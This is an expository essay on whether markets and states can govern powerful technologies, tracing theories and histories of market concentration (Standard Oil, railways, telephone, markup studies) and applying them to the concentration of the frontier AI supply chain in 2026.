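# Whether market and state institutions can govern powerful technologies

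## The question, the argument and its terms

Markets and states are the two main institutions through which people in large societies decide who may build a technology, who may use it and who pays when it does harm. Some argue that unregulated markets drift toward monopoly, that a private firm with enough power starts to coerce people, and that something like a state appears wherever one is missing. If they are right, some authority will govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whatever anyone chooses, and the open questions are which authority it will be and how well it will govern.

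### Markets, states and governance

A market is an institution in which people or organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money. Examples include a town's vegetable stalls and the world trade in computer chips. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), a competitive market has many buyers and sellers and comparable goods, and neither side knows more than the other. A monopoly is a market with one seller, or with one seller strong enough to set the terms.

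Every working market has some rules, because trade needs somebody to settle who owns what and to enforce contracts. An "unregulated" market is therefore best understood as one with no rules beyond those that protect people, property and contracts. Luigi Zingales, a Chicago economist, argued in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate that the question to ask is who sets the rules, and in whose interest.

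The usual definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. For example, a shop guard may hold a thief until the police arrive because the law lets her. A state's government is the set of organs through which it acts.

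Weber thought the state could be defined only by its means, not its ends, so a tyranny counts as a state just as a democracy does. By "legitimate" force he meant force that people consider legitimate. Philosophers often mean something more demanding. In *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Vallentyne (2006) calls a state legitimate when its use of force is typically morally permissible, and treats whether people have a duty to obey it as a separate question. An organisation can meet Weber's definition even if its use of force is not typically permissible and people have no duty to obey it.

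Governance means making rules for a technology and getting people to obey them, whether or not a government does it. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, an essay from an AI policy group, gives two American examples of governance by private bodies. Railway companies, meeting as the General Time Convention, standardised time zones, track gauges and signalling among themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private membership body, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

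### Externalities and public goods

Economists who admire markets still find work for a state, and they usually give one of two reasons.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory's smoke harms neighbours who never bought its goods, and a honey producer's bees pollinate the orchards of people who never bought honey. Both are stock examples that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The price of the factory's goods doesn't include the cost of the smoke, so the factory emits more than it would if its owners had to pay that cost. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this by adding the missing cost to the price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the ideal tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders, which governments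 often struggle to estimate.

The other reason is public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay, and which one person's use does not reduce. Suppose two neighbours each value a streetlight at 100 and it costs 150, figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for a similar case. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead (100 − 75). If only one pays, that neighbour loses 50 (100 − 150) and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each neighbour does better by not paying, whatever the other does, because 100 is more than 25 and zero is better than a loss of 50. So neither pays and the street stays dark, although the light is worth 200 to them together. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

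Security is the public good that matters most for the argument about states. An army or police force that keeps a district safe also protects residents who refuse to pay for it. Many economists conclude that a state must supply such goods and tax people to cover the cost. Others find this conclusion hasty, and Econlib's *Public Goods and Externalities* argues that markets often solve public goods problems in ways most people never notice. Technology can also change whether a good is public. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital equipment let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

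### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Unregulated markets tend to concentrate, until one seller or a few can set the terms.
2. Concentrated private power becomes coercive.
3. Where no one holds a monopoly of force, someone acquires it.
4. So somebody will govern any powerful technology.
5. Whether they govern it well depends on conditions that (1) to (4) do not supply.

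The claim about concentration describes a tendency, so a few competitive industries do not refute it. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, makes a version of this claim about technology. Kurz argues that all firms may survive ordinary price competition with lower profits, but a technology race leaves only one winner or a few. The winners then buy competitors and collect patents until potential rivals would rather cooperate than compete.

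Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they have a right to be. People disagree about what others have a right to, and much of the dispute over (2) comes from this disagreement. A robber who demands a wallet with threats is clearly coercing the victim. It is harder to say whether a dominant firm coerces a customer by threatening to cut them off, because it is unclear whether the customer had a right to the service.

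The claim about force has a theoretical side and a historical one. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1974 book Vallentyne discusses, tried to derive a state from competing firms that sell protection. The historical claim is that the state is a convergent institution, meaning that separate societies reach it from different starting points. This does not imply that states are inevitable, or that they are good or bad.

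The "so" in (4) needs a further step, because an organisation can hold a monopoly of force and still make no rules for a given technology. If a state leaves a technology alone, and (1) and (2) are true, a few companies will have enough power to impose terms on their customers and smaller rivals, and will govern the technology through those terms. Vasiliki Bednar told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that where the public sets no rules, private actors can become "de facto regulators". The governing "somebody" may also be many organisations at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* argues that liberal democracies have always had intrusive surveillance and social control, but have left much of it to competing private organisations, through means such as credit scores and workplace policies.

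Even if everything before it is true, (4) fails if so many people can copy and run a technology that no state or company can enforce its rules. Defenders of the argument have to show that this will not happen or will not last.

Statement (5) follows almost directly from Weber's definition. If force is what makes an organisation a state, then proof that a state will exist is no evidence about what its rulers will want.

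### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether the state can govern AI has three parts: whether there will be an authority, whether it can control the technology, and whether it will use that control for the people it governs.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if states always form, their officials may not be able to find out what goes on inside an AI company. That takes state capacity, a government's ability to find out what is happening and to carry out its decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes two reasons why AI strains state capacity. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. Companies also keep private much of what they know about their training data and their own safety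 tests.

A clumsy regulator may leave the rule-making to the companies. So people also make the opposite mistake when they conclude from the clumsiness of governments that AI can do without an authority.

Control can also serve the wrong people. Zingales gives the example of limits on the number of places in medical schools. These limits are effective, but he thinks they reflect the influence of vested interests. When a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, this is called regulatory capture. Rulers who firmly control AI could also use it to stay in power, and evidence that they controlled it would then be bad news for the people they governed.

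### Frontier AI and its makers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert science questions and do many other tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an act in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known AI companies, held the top three places in the ranking published with Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Other developers are close behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Grok 4.7, Muse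 Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat that month's overall leader on a test of office work. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counted roughly five notable models from American organisations for every three Chinese ones in 2025. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

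Much of the danger from these models falls on people outside the sale, which makes it an externality. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the damage, although it had no part in the deal between the AI company and its customer. Faivre and Cen argue that the same is true of catastrophes, since the companies collect the gains from frontier development while society and future generations carry a small chance of enormous harm. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found the same split between the people most exposed to AI risks and the companies and public bodies responsible for preventing them. It describes this split as normal, since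 airline passengers do not design the aircraft either. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, however, people at AI companies could not escape a global catastrophe, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the danger as one that falls on all the competitors alike. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race, even though the shared danger ought to make AI companies more careful than ordinary polluters. A company that expects its rival to take the same gamble gains little safety by holding back, and it still counts only its own share of a loss that everyone would suffer.

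### The main camps

Market anarchists believe that firms could sell defence and settle disputes in open competition, with no state. Defenders of the limited state want one that protects people against violence, theft, fraud and breach of contract, and does nothing more without everyone's consent. Advocates of strong AI regulation want governments to bind AI companies with enforceable safety rules. Many people outside that camp also support some government rules. Thayer, in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, argues from the political right for rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, but not heavy-handed ones. Antimonopoly writers mainly want to prevent concentrated private power. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a small group of entrenched companies already controls the technology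 that the many new AI applications depend on.

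## Do unregulated markets become monopolies?

The best-known early statement that markets concentrate is in the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867), which distinguishes concentration from centralisation. Marx used "concentration" to mean the growth of one capital as its owner reinvests the profit, and "centralisation" to mean the joining of existing capitals when one firm buys or ruins another. Concentration can go no faster than a society accumulates wealth, and new firms may form in the meantime. Centralisation can happen without any growth, and Marx thought its limit in any industry was a single capital. He argued that it happens because larger firms produce more cheaply and undersell smaller ones, and credit helps them buy up the losers.

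*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a research brief from the University of Chicago's BFI, traces the question from Marx through Lenin, who thought concentration was inevitable, to economists who still ask whether it is a coincidence or a law. Economists today use "concentration" to mean the share of a market or an economy that the largest firms hold, however they gained it.

### Costs that fall with size

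Suppose a water company spends a fixed amount F on pipes each year and a further amount c on each customer. With q customers its average cost is

AC = F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost F is 1,000,000 and the cost per customer c is 2, in a town of 100,000 customers. One company serving the whole town has an average cost of 10 + 2 = 12. Two companies with 50,000 customers each need two sets of pipes, so each has an average cost of 20 + 2 = 22. One company can supply this town more cheaply than two, so it is a natural monopoly. Two companies would also not last long there. If one reaches 60,000 customers, its average cost falls to about 18.67, while its rival's rises to 27. At a price of 20, the leader makes a profit and the rival loses 7 on every customer.

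The result depends on how large the market is compared with the fixed cost. With ten million customers, one firm's average cost would be 2.10 and that of two equal firms 2.20, a gap that slightly better service could make up for. Average cost may also rise as a firm grows and becomes harder to manage. Adam Smith thought large companies were impossible to govern, but *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann) notes that they have survived and prevailed.

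William Baumol and two colleagues went further in 1982 with their theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a single seller may have no power over price. If the water company charges 15, a newcomer can offer 14, take the whole town at an average cost of 12, earn 200,000 and leave when the old company cuts its price. The threat of such entry is enough to hold the price at 12, but only if the newcomer can recover its investment when it leaves. A water company can't move its buried pipes, but an airline can move its aircraft to another route. Airlines were therefore the favourite example of the theory's supporters. Yet studies of American fares after deregulation in 1978 found that rivals already flying a route lowered fares more than potential rivals did.

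Costs can fall with experience as well as with size. The engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. At that rate, a firm whose first aircraft cost 100 can build its eighth for about 51, while a newcomer still has to pay 100 for its first. This advantage lasts only as long as the experience stays inside the firm, and rivals can gain it by hiring the firm's workers or taking its products apart. Prewitt's *The Progress Paradox* recalls the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that in an efficient market others copy research results at once, so firms have little reason to pay for research.

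### Networks and escalating costs

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. A hundred people on one telephone network can form 4,950 pairs. If they are split between two unconnected networks of 50, only 2,450 pairs can talk. A new subscriber will usually choose the larger network, which makes it larger still.

Rival networks can prevent this by connecting to each other, as email providers do, and people can prevent it by using several networks at once. The economist Joseph Schumpeter also argued, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), that the competition that matters comes from new products, which destroy a dominant firm's market rather than take a share of it. Facebook displaced MySpace in this way within a few years. Kurz, writing for Project Syndicate, denies that such "creative destruction" restores competition, because dominant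 firms can easily buy the technologies that might replace theirs. Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and Prewitt notes that American regulators approved both purchases with minimal conditions. Whether new products restore competition therefore depends partly on which acquisitions regulators allow.

Markets often grow without making room for more firms, contrary to what the water example suggested. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient plant. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose them. The main examples are advertising and research. When the market doubles, a better product or a stronger brand earns twice as much, so each firm spends more to get ahead. If F doubles along with q, then F/q does not fall,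 and the larger market has no room for additional firms. Sutton compared food industries across six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated for plain goods such as salt and sugar, but for heavily advertised goods such as breakfast cereal, a few firms kept most of the sales even in the largest countries. His theory predicts a few large firms, but seldom a monopoly.

Harold Demsetz, an economist at UCLA, argued in 1973 that people get the causation in such patterns backwards. In his view, some firms grow because they are better at their work and customers prefer them, and the industry then looks concentrated. Breaking them up would raise costs. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats size as proof of wrongdoing, but it doesn't refute the premise, which is about where markets end up. If a firm can produce at a unit cost of 8 and its best rival at 12, customers are no worse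 off than they would be without the firm, but it can still set any price up to 12.

### Mergers, cartels and the state

Marx's centralisation is the quickest route to monopoly. Kurz reports that more than 2,000 American firms merged into 157 large ones between 1895 and 1904. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux could trace the market shares of 93 of these mergers, and 42 of them gave the new firm more than 70% of its industry, so Kurz's claim that the mergers left a powerful monopolist in virtually every sector is too strong.

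Firms can also stay separate and form a cartel, an agreement to keep prices up or output down. A cartel has its own free-rider problem. Every seller benefits from the high price whether or not it limits its own output, so each member gains by secretly selling more. A higher price also makes the industry more attractive to firms outside the agreement. Protection agencies that tried to fix prices would face the same difficulties.

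The market anarchist Murray Rothbard concluded in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that lasting monopolies need the state. Tariffs keep out foreign rivals, licences keep out domestic ones, and patents forbid copying. He added that a firm that took over all its suppliers would have no market prices to judge its costs by, and would start to waste resources.

The answer depends partly on what "monopoly" means. Rothbard used the word for a grant of privilege from the state, and in that sense an unregulated market cannot contain one. Under other definitions, the question is historical and can be checked. The answer also depends on what counts as an unregulated market, because Kurz's technology winners rely heavily on patents. Anyone who regards patents as ordinary property will say that the free market produces such winners, but Rothbard could blame the state because he thought patents were state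 privileges.

The history of the American telephone industry offers some support to both sides. In Prewitt's account, many new operators entered and prices fell when Bell's early patents expired in 1894, as Rothbard would predict. During the financial crisis of 1907, AT&T bought many small operators and gained an effective monopoly of long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised to let smaller operators use those lines, and in return its monopoly became more or less legal. The state thus entrenched a monopoly that AT&T had already built through purchases and control of a network.

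### Standard Oil and the railways

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly a tenth of American oil in 1870 and about 90% by 1880, and no patent or licence explains its rise. In early 1872 it bought most of its competitors in Cleveland within a few weeks. Defenders of the first premise treat the company as their model case because it held a dominant share for some thirty years under laws that did little more than protect property and contracts.

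Defenders of the market point to the price of kerosene, which fell by more than half between 1870 and 1885 as Standard Oil cut its costs. The economist John McGee went through the trial record in 1958 and found little sign that Standard had ruined rivals by selling below cost. It had mostly bought them, which was cheaper. Its market share had also slipped to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. New oilfields had opened in Texas, and electric light was replacing kerosene.

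That decline is weaker evidence for self-correction than it looks, because Texas had antitrust laws that helped keep Standard out of the new fields. The low prices are not conclusive either. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard gained its position by policing a cartel of railways. It shifted its shipments between lines so that each got its agreed share, and the railways rewarded it with lower rates than its rivals paid. If they are right, Standard's advantage came partly from efficiency and partly from a deal with the railways that no competitor could match.

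The railways needed such help because their cartels kept breaking down. A railway has enormous fixed costs, but carrying one more wagon costs it little. Where several lines connected the same two cities, each was tempted to cut its rates toward the cost of carrying that extra wagon, and at those rates none could pay for its track. In 1879 the lines that carried freight east from Chicago formed the Joint Executive Committee, which gave each a share of the traffic. Robert Porter's 1983 study of the committee's weekly records from 1880 to 1886 found that the members cooperated in most weeks, charging about two-thirds more than during their price wars. But the price wars kept recurring, and the courts would not enforce the agreements.

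Congress banned these pools in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that many railway managers had wanted federal regulation because they could not keep prices up by themselves. Market anarchists like this argument, and it has some force for the routes between big cities. But a farmer whose town had only one line faced a monopoly even without a cartel, and railways often charged more for a short trip from such a town than for a longer one between cities where they competed. Competition also did not last after the pools failed, and by 1906 about seven groups controlled two-thirds of American track. The ban on pools may have encouraged the mergers that formed these groups, so the mergers don't clearly show what an unregulated market would have done.

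### A century of larger firms

Single cases don't show how common such outcomes are. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. The tax authority had published the number of corporations in each size band and their total assets, sales or income, which the economists used to estimate the largest firms' shares. The top 1% of corporations owned 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The top 0.1%'s share rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. The table gives the top 1%'s average share of assets by decade.

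| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Utilities and transport | 82% | 95% | 97% |

Concentration rose more in industries that had higher fixed costs and used technology more intensively, as the cost mechanisms would predict. Output also grew faster in those industries, which is consistent with Demsetz's argument.

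The same pattern appears abroad. In six countries with sales data, including Germany, France and the United States, Ma and colleagues found that the top 1% of firms' share of sales rose from around 50% in the 1950s to about 80% in the 2010s. The largest employers' share of jobs stayed near 50%, perhaps because big firms grew by buying machines instead of hiring. One country's laws can't easily explain a trend this long and widespread.

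This concentration is also far from monopoly. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from some 4,600 firms to some 58,000, which is too many to set the terms. The trend still appears when the number of firms is fixed. The hundred largest manufacturers held around 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s. Yet profits as a share of sales show no long-run trend, and Kwon and colleagues say they do not measure market power. Kurz estimates that monopoly profits took 31% of corporate income before 1914 and have taken about 25% since 1981, but his estimates depend on what he considers a normal return on capital, which he subtracts first.

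The difference between a company's size and its market power is clearest at the local level. Ma and colleagues mention a modest rental company that has almost a monopoly in one Chicago neighbourhood, and probably has more market power there than most Walmart stores have in theirs. Large companies can also have less market power than the small ones they replace. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, imagine a country in which every city has a single, locally owned hardware shop. Two national chains then replace these shops in every city. Each customer now has two shops to choose from instead of one, even though the number of sellers nationally has fallen from thousands to two.

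Researchers disagree about whether this happened. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2018) found that local concentration fell between 1990 and 2014 while national concentration rose, and that local concentration dropped for at least seven years after a top firm opened a local site. However, the company that supplied the data had estimated most of the local sales figures. *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) used census records of every American retailer's sales and found that local and national concentration rose together. The census records are better evidence for retail, and they count against the comforting version of the hardware story, in which local concentration falls as national chains expand.

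The definition of a product matters as much as the geographic area of a market. Official statistics put toothpaste and laundry detergent in one industry. Shapiro and Yurukoglu prefer a study, co-authored by Yurukoglu, that used consumer surveys to define several hundred narrow markets, such as mouthwash. In the median market, the top four firms' share fell from about 77.5% in 1994 to 72.5% in 2019. Mergers raised concentration over the period, but shifts in sales among existing firms lowered it by more. So Marx's centralisation did occur in these markets, but the larger firms did not steadily outgrow the smaller ones. The median market was still concentrated in 2019, with four firms making nearly three-quarters of sales.

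### Power over price

The markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, is a better sign of market power. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups increased and sales shifted to the firms that charged them.

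Nobody can read marginal cost off a company's accounts, so the estimate goes through a formula:

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold.

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of its variable inputs. A firm with sales of 160, costs of 100 and a θ of 0.85 has a markup of 1.36. The result depends on how θ is estimated and which firms are in the sample.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* under the same title, found that the original computer code had dropped 27% of the observations, which the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations came from firms, such as Ford and UPS, that had not reported their overheads separately. With these observations restored, nearly all of the rise in the average markup came from finance, where the accounts count interest received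 as sales but usually exclude interest paid from costs. Without finance, the average markup rose from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to only about 1.35 three decades later.

De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few small drug companies with costs but hardly any sales had distorted the new estimates. The critics answered that the rise is still only half as large as first estimated when those companies are excluded, and that removing the whole drug industry makes little difference. himaginary (2025) describes the exchange in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, a Japanese economics blog. The critics have the stronger argument, and the figure of 1.61 should no longer be quoted as settled. But the critics' own estimates still support two of the original findings, that sales moved toward firms with high markups and that the highest markups rose, though by about half as much.

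Studies that observe prices directly avoid some of these problems. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024) examined more than 100 kinds of consumer product and found that markups rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019. Real prices rose only slightly, and most of the increase in markups came from falling costs. Fierce competition would have forced firms to pass those savings on to their customers. These firms kept much of the money, which suggests they had some power over prices, even though few shoppers would have noticed an increase.

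Economists still dispute what caused the shift toward large firms with high markups. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2023) studied American census records for six sectors from 1982 to 2012. They argue that globalisation and new technology sent customers to the most productive firms, which they call superstars. In their data, the industries where concentration rose most also had the fastest productivity growth. Europe showed similar trends even though its antitrust authorities had been tougher on large firms, so they doubt that weak enforcement is the main cause. Baker and Scott Morton argue that American market power has grown for decades, because several methods with different weaknesses all lead to that conclusion. The superstar account explains more of the evidence on concentration, but a firm that wins its position by being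 better can then use it to keep competitors out.

### Which industries concentrate

None of the modern data come from an unregulated market. The United States has had a federal antitrust law since 1890, and it also has patents, tariffs and licences. Antitrust law may have reduced concentration, while the other policies may have increased it. No study separates these effects well enough to show what would happen without any of these policies.

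The claim that unregulated markets in general become monopolies is therefore too strong. Farming and construction have stayed less concentrated than other sectors for a century, and most concentrated industries have several large firms. But a market does tend toward a few sellers when fixed costs are large compared with demand, or when firms can keep winning customers by spending more on research or advertising. It tends toward one seller when users need to be on the same network, or when a second set of pipes or tracks would be wasteful. In both cases, the leading firms keep their position if newcomers cannot recover their investment, customers have no close substitute, and the leaders are free to buy their challengers. New technology can still displace such firms, but that can take decades, as Standard Oil's long dominance shows.

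The rest of the argument needs only this narrower premise. Railways, refineries and telephone networks were a small part of the economy, but many other businesses could not operate without them. Frontier AI, with its high development costs, may be another such industry.

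## Is the AI industry becoming a monopoly?

The AI industry is a chain of markets, some much closer to monopoly than others. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides it into four layers: chips, the cloud companies that rent out computers, models, and applications. When someone typed a question into ChatGPT in 2024, OpenAI's application passed it to an OpenAI model. The model ran in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that the American company Nvidia had designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC had made.

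Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A single seller scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500 (4 × 25²). American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to most of the AI supply chain. The table gives those results, except for the cloud figures, which come from third-quarter 2026 market shares in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

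| Market | Serious suppliers | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 1 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 1 dominant | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | 1 dominant, 4 main rivals | 86% | about 7,400 or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 3 large | 26% | about 1,350 |
| Use of frontier models | 4 or more | 19% | 1,149 |

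### Chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. These firms sell to the whole industry, so their position doesn't by itself give one AI company control of the market for models. It matters more when capacity is short and some customers have to go without.

Akimitsu argues that scarcity is a greater danger than price for many inputs at the start of the supply chain. If a metal makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, tripling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.2%. But without the metal, nobody can make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024.

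Nvidia dominates the design of accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. It has about 90% of the accelerator market, according to Xia's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), and about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The second figure is probably lower because Google and Amazon partly fill their data centres with chips they designed themselves.

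Nvidia's prices are stronger evidence of market power than either share. Xia reports that its best accelerators sell for about $30,000 each, with a profit margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Margins like that attract rivals, and about 150 companies are now developing AI chips. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and Google and Amazon have begun to sell their chips to others. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes customers who were switching even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. But Nvidia has secured much of TSMC's best manufacturing capacity, which rivals need however good their designs are.

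### Cloud computing and applications

Amazon had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, after two years of slow growth, but that share has since fallen to about 61%. Newcomers were able to enter because the market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion for the quarter. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, has 3%. Anthropic has 2%, although it also depends on the large cloud companies for computing power.

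Applications don't form a single market, since a programming assistant can't replace software that writes up doctors' notes. An overall market share would therefore mean little. A small company can enter cheaply by renting a model instead of training one, and Narechania and Sitaraman accept that the application layer is booming. But they worry because the companies that supply the models also sell applications. OpenAI, for example, can copy a customer's product or give its own products better access to its models.

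### Models

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. The usage figures in the table come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. These figures make the market look more open than it is, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch and its data exclude ChatGPT's subscribers and companies that buy directly from a provider. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) says that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70% of the commercial market for language models. That estimate and OpenRouter's figures are measured too differently to show that OpenAI's share has collapsed since.

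Counting companies also makes them look more independent than they are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents. It found that Google and Anthropic had investment, supply and partnership ties, and that Nvidia had invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and OpenAI had ties in all 48 months of the data. A company that supplies a rival or owns part of it has less reason to put it out of business, and also has more ways to restrain it.

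Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network, but their evidence is mixed. The most connected tenth of companies hold a growing share of the ties, but adding hundreds of tiny firms to a network can produce that result without making the leaders stronger. They also report a rise in the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same Herfindahl-Hirschman score, which suggests falling concentration. Their data are counts of reported relationships, so a brief partnership announcement can count as much as a contract worth billions.

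### The case for concentration

Training a frontier model has a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so the cost per user falls as a company grows, as it did for the water company. A growing market could make room for more companies if training costs stayed the same. But the computing power used in training runs has doubled about every six months, according to a study Akimitsu cites, and this growth fits Sutton's account of escalating sunk costs.

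In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which builds on *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the economics of AI favor large companies. One reason is economies of scope. The same general-purpose model can write software, translate and draft contracts, so a company that sells all three services pays for training only once. Computing power, data and skilled staff give large companies a further advantage. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition among the leading companies at the time, but warned that one of them might later dominate the market or that companies might extend their power from one layer of the AI industry to the next.

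Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, even on a narrow economic definition. This is plausible as a claim about cost, since four companies that train similar models pay for much of the same work four times. But the industry still has several competing companies. Investors and customers have so far paid for the duplication, partly because each new model may be better than its rivals.

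In a 2024 article, Narechania and Sitaraman forecast that the basic structure of the AI industry would stay stable enough to regulate. That forecast has held up well for chips and cloud computing, where the same firms still lead, but less well for models. They called open development an imperfect substitute for other competition. It still is, but open-weight models now compete with the leading models far more closely than that phrase suggests.

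Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, made a bolder forecast, that antitrust law will cease to work. In Crane's view, the law depends on four assumptions that AI and related technologies will undermine:

- Competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want and who can produce it cheaply.
- Competition is needed to give producers good incentives.
- Very large firms are not inevitable.
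- Courts and regulators can detect and stop anticompetitive conduct.

Crane argues that AI could learn what customers want without market prices, and could collude or shut out rivals in ways that existing prohibitions don't cover. Technologies that scale almost without limit would produce a few "megafirms". Governments would then regulate the goals these firms give their AI systems, perhaps by requiring the systems to maximise social welfare.

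Crane's forecast covered "years or decades", so two years of competition among AI companies can't refute it. The proposed remedy looks weaker, because it assumes that an AI system's goals are easy to see in what programmers write. Today's models acquire much of their behaviour in training, and their makers can't directly inspect the goals they have learned. Akimitsu gives a more ordinary reason American antitrust law may fail: many of the most concentrated suppliers are under foreign or state control.

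### How close the followers are

The lead in AI models moved between companies in the autumn of 2026. If the market were tipping toward a monopoly, one company should have been pulling away from the rest. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' general index on October 23 with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Five days later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above Google's previous model. By December 3, Anthropic again had the best publicly available model, though on a separate Artificial Analysis index that compares models over time.

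Prices also suggest competition. Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found in November that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched the leading Claude models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Low prices may not last if investors are subsidizing them, but customers can switch in the meantime.

Open-weight models limit the power of all the closed providers, because a customer who downloads one no longer needs its maker's permission to use it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

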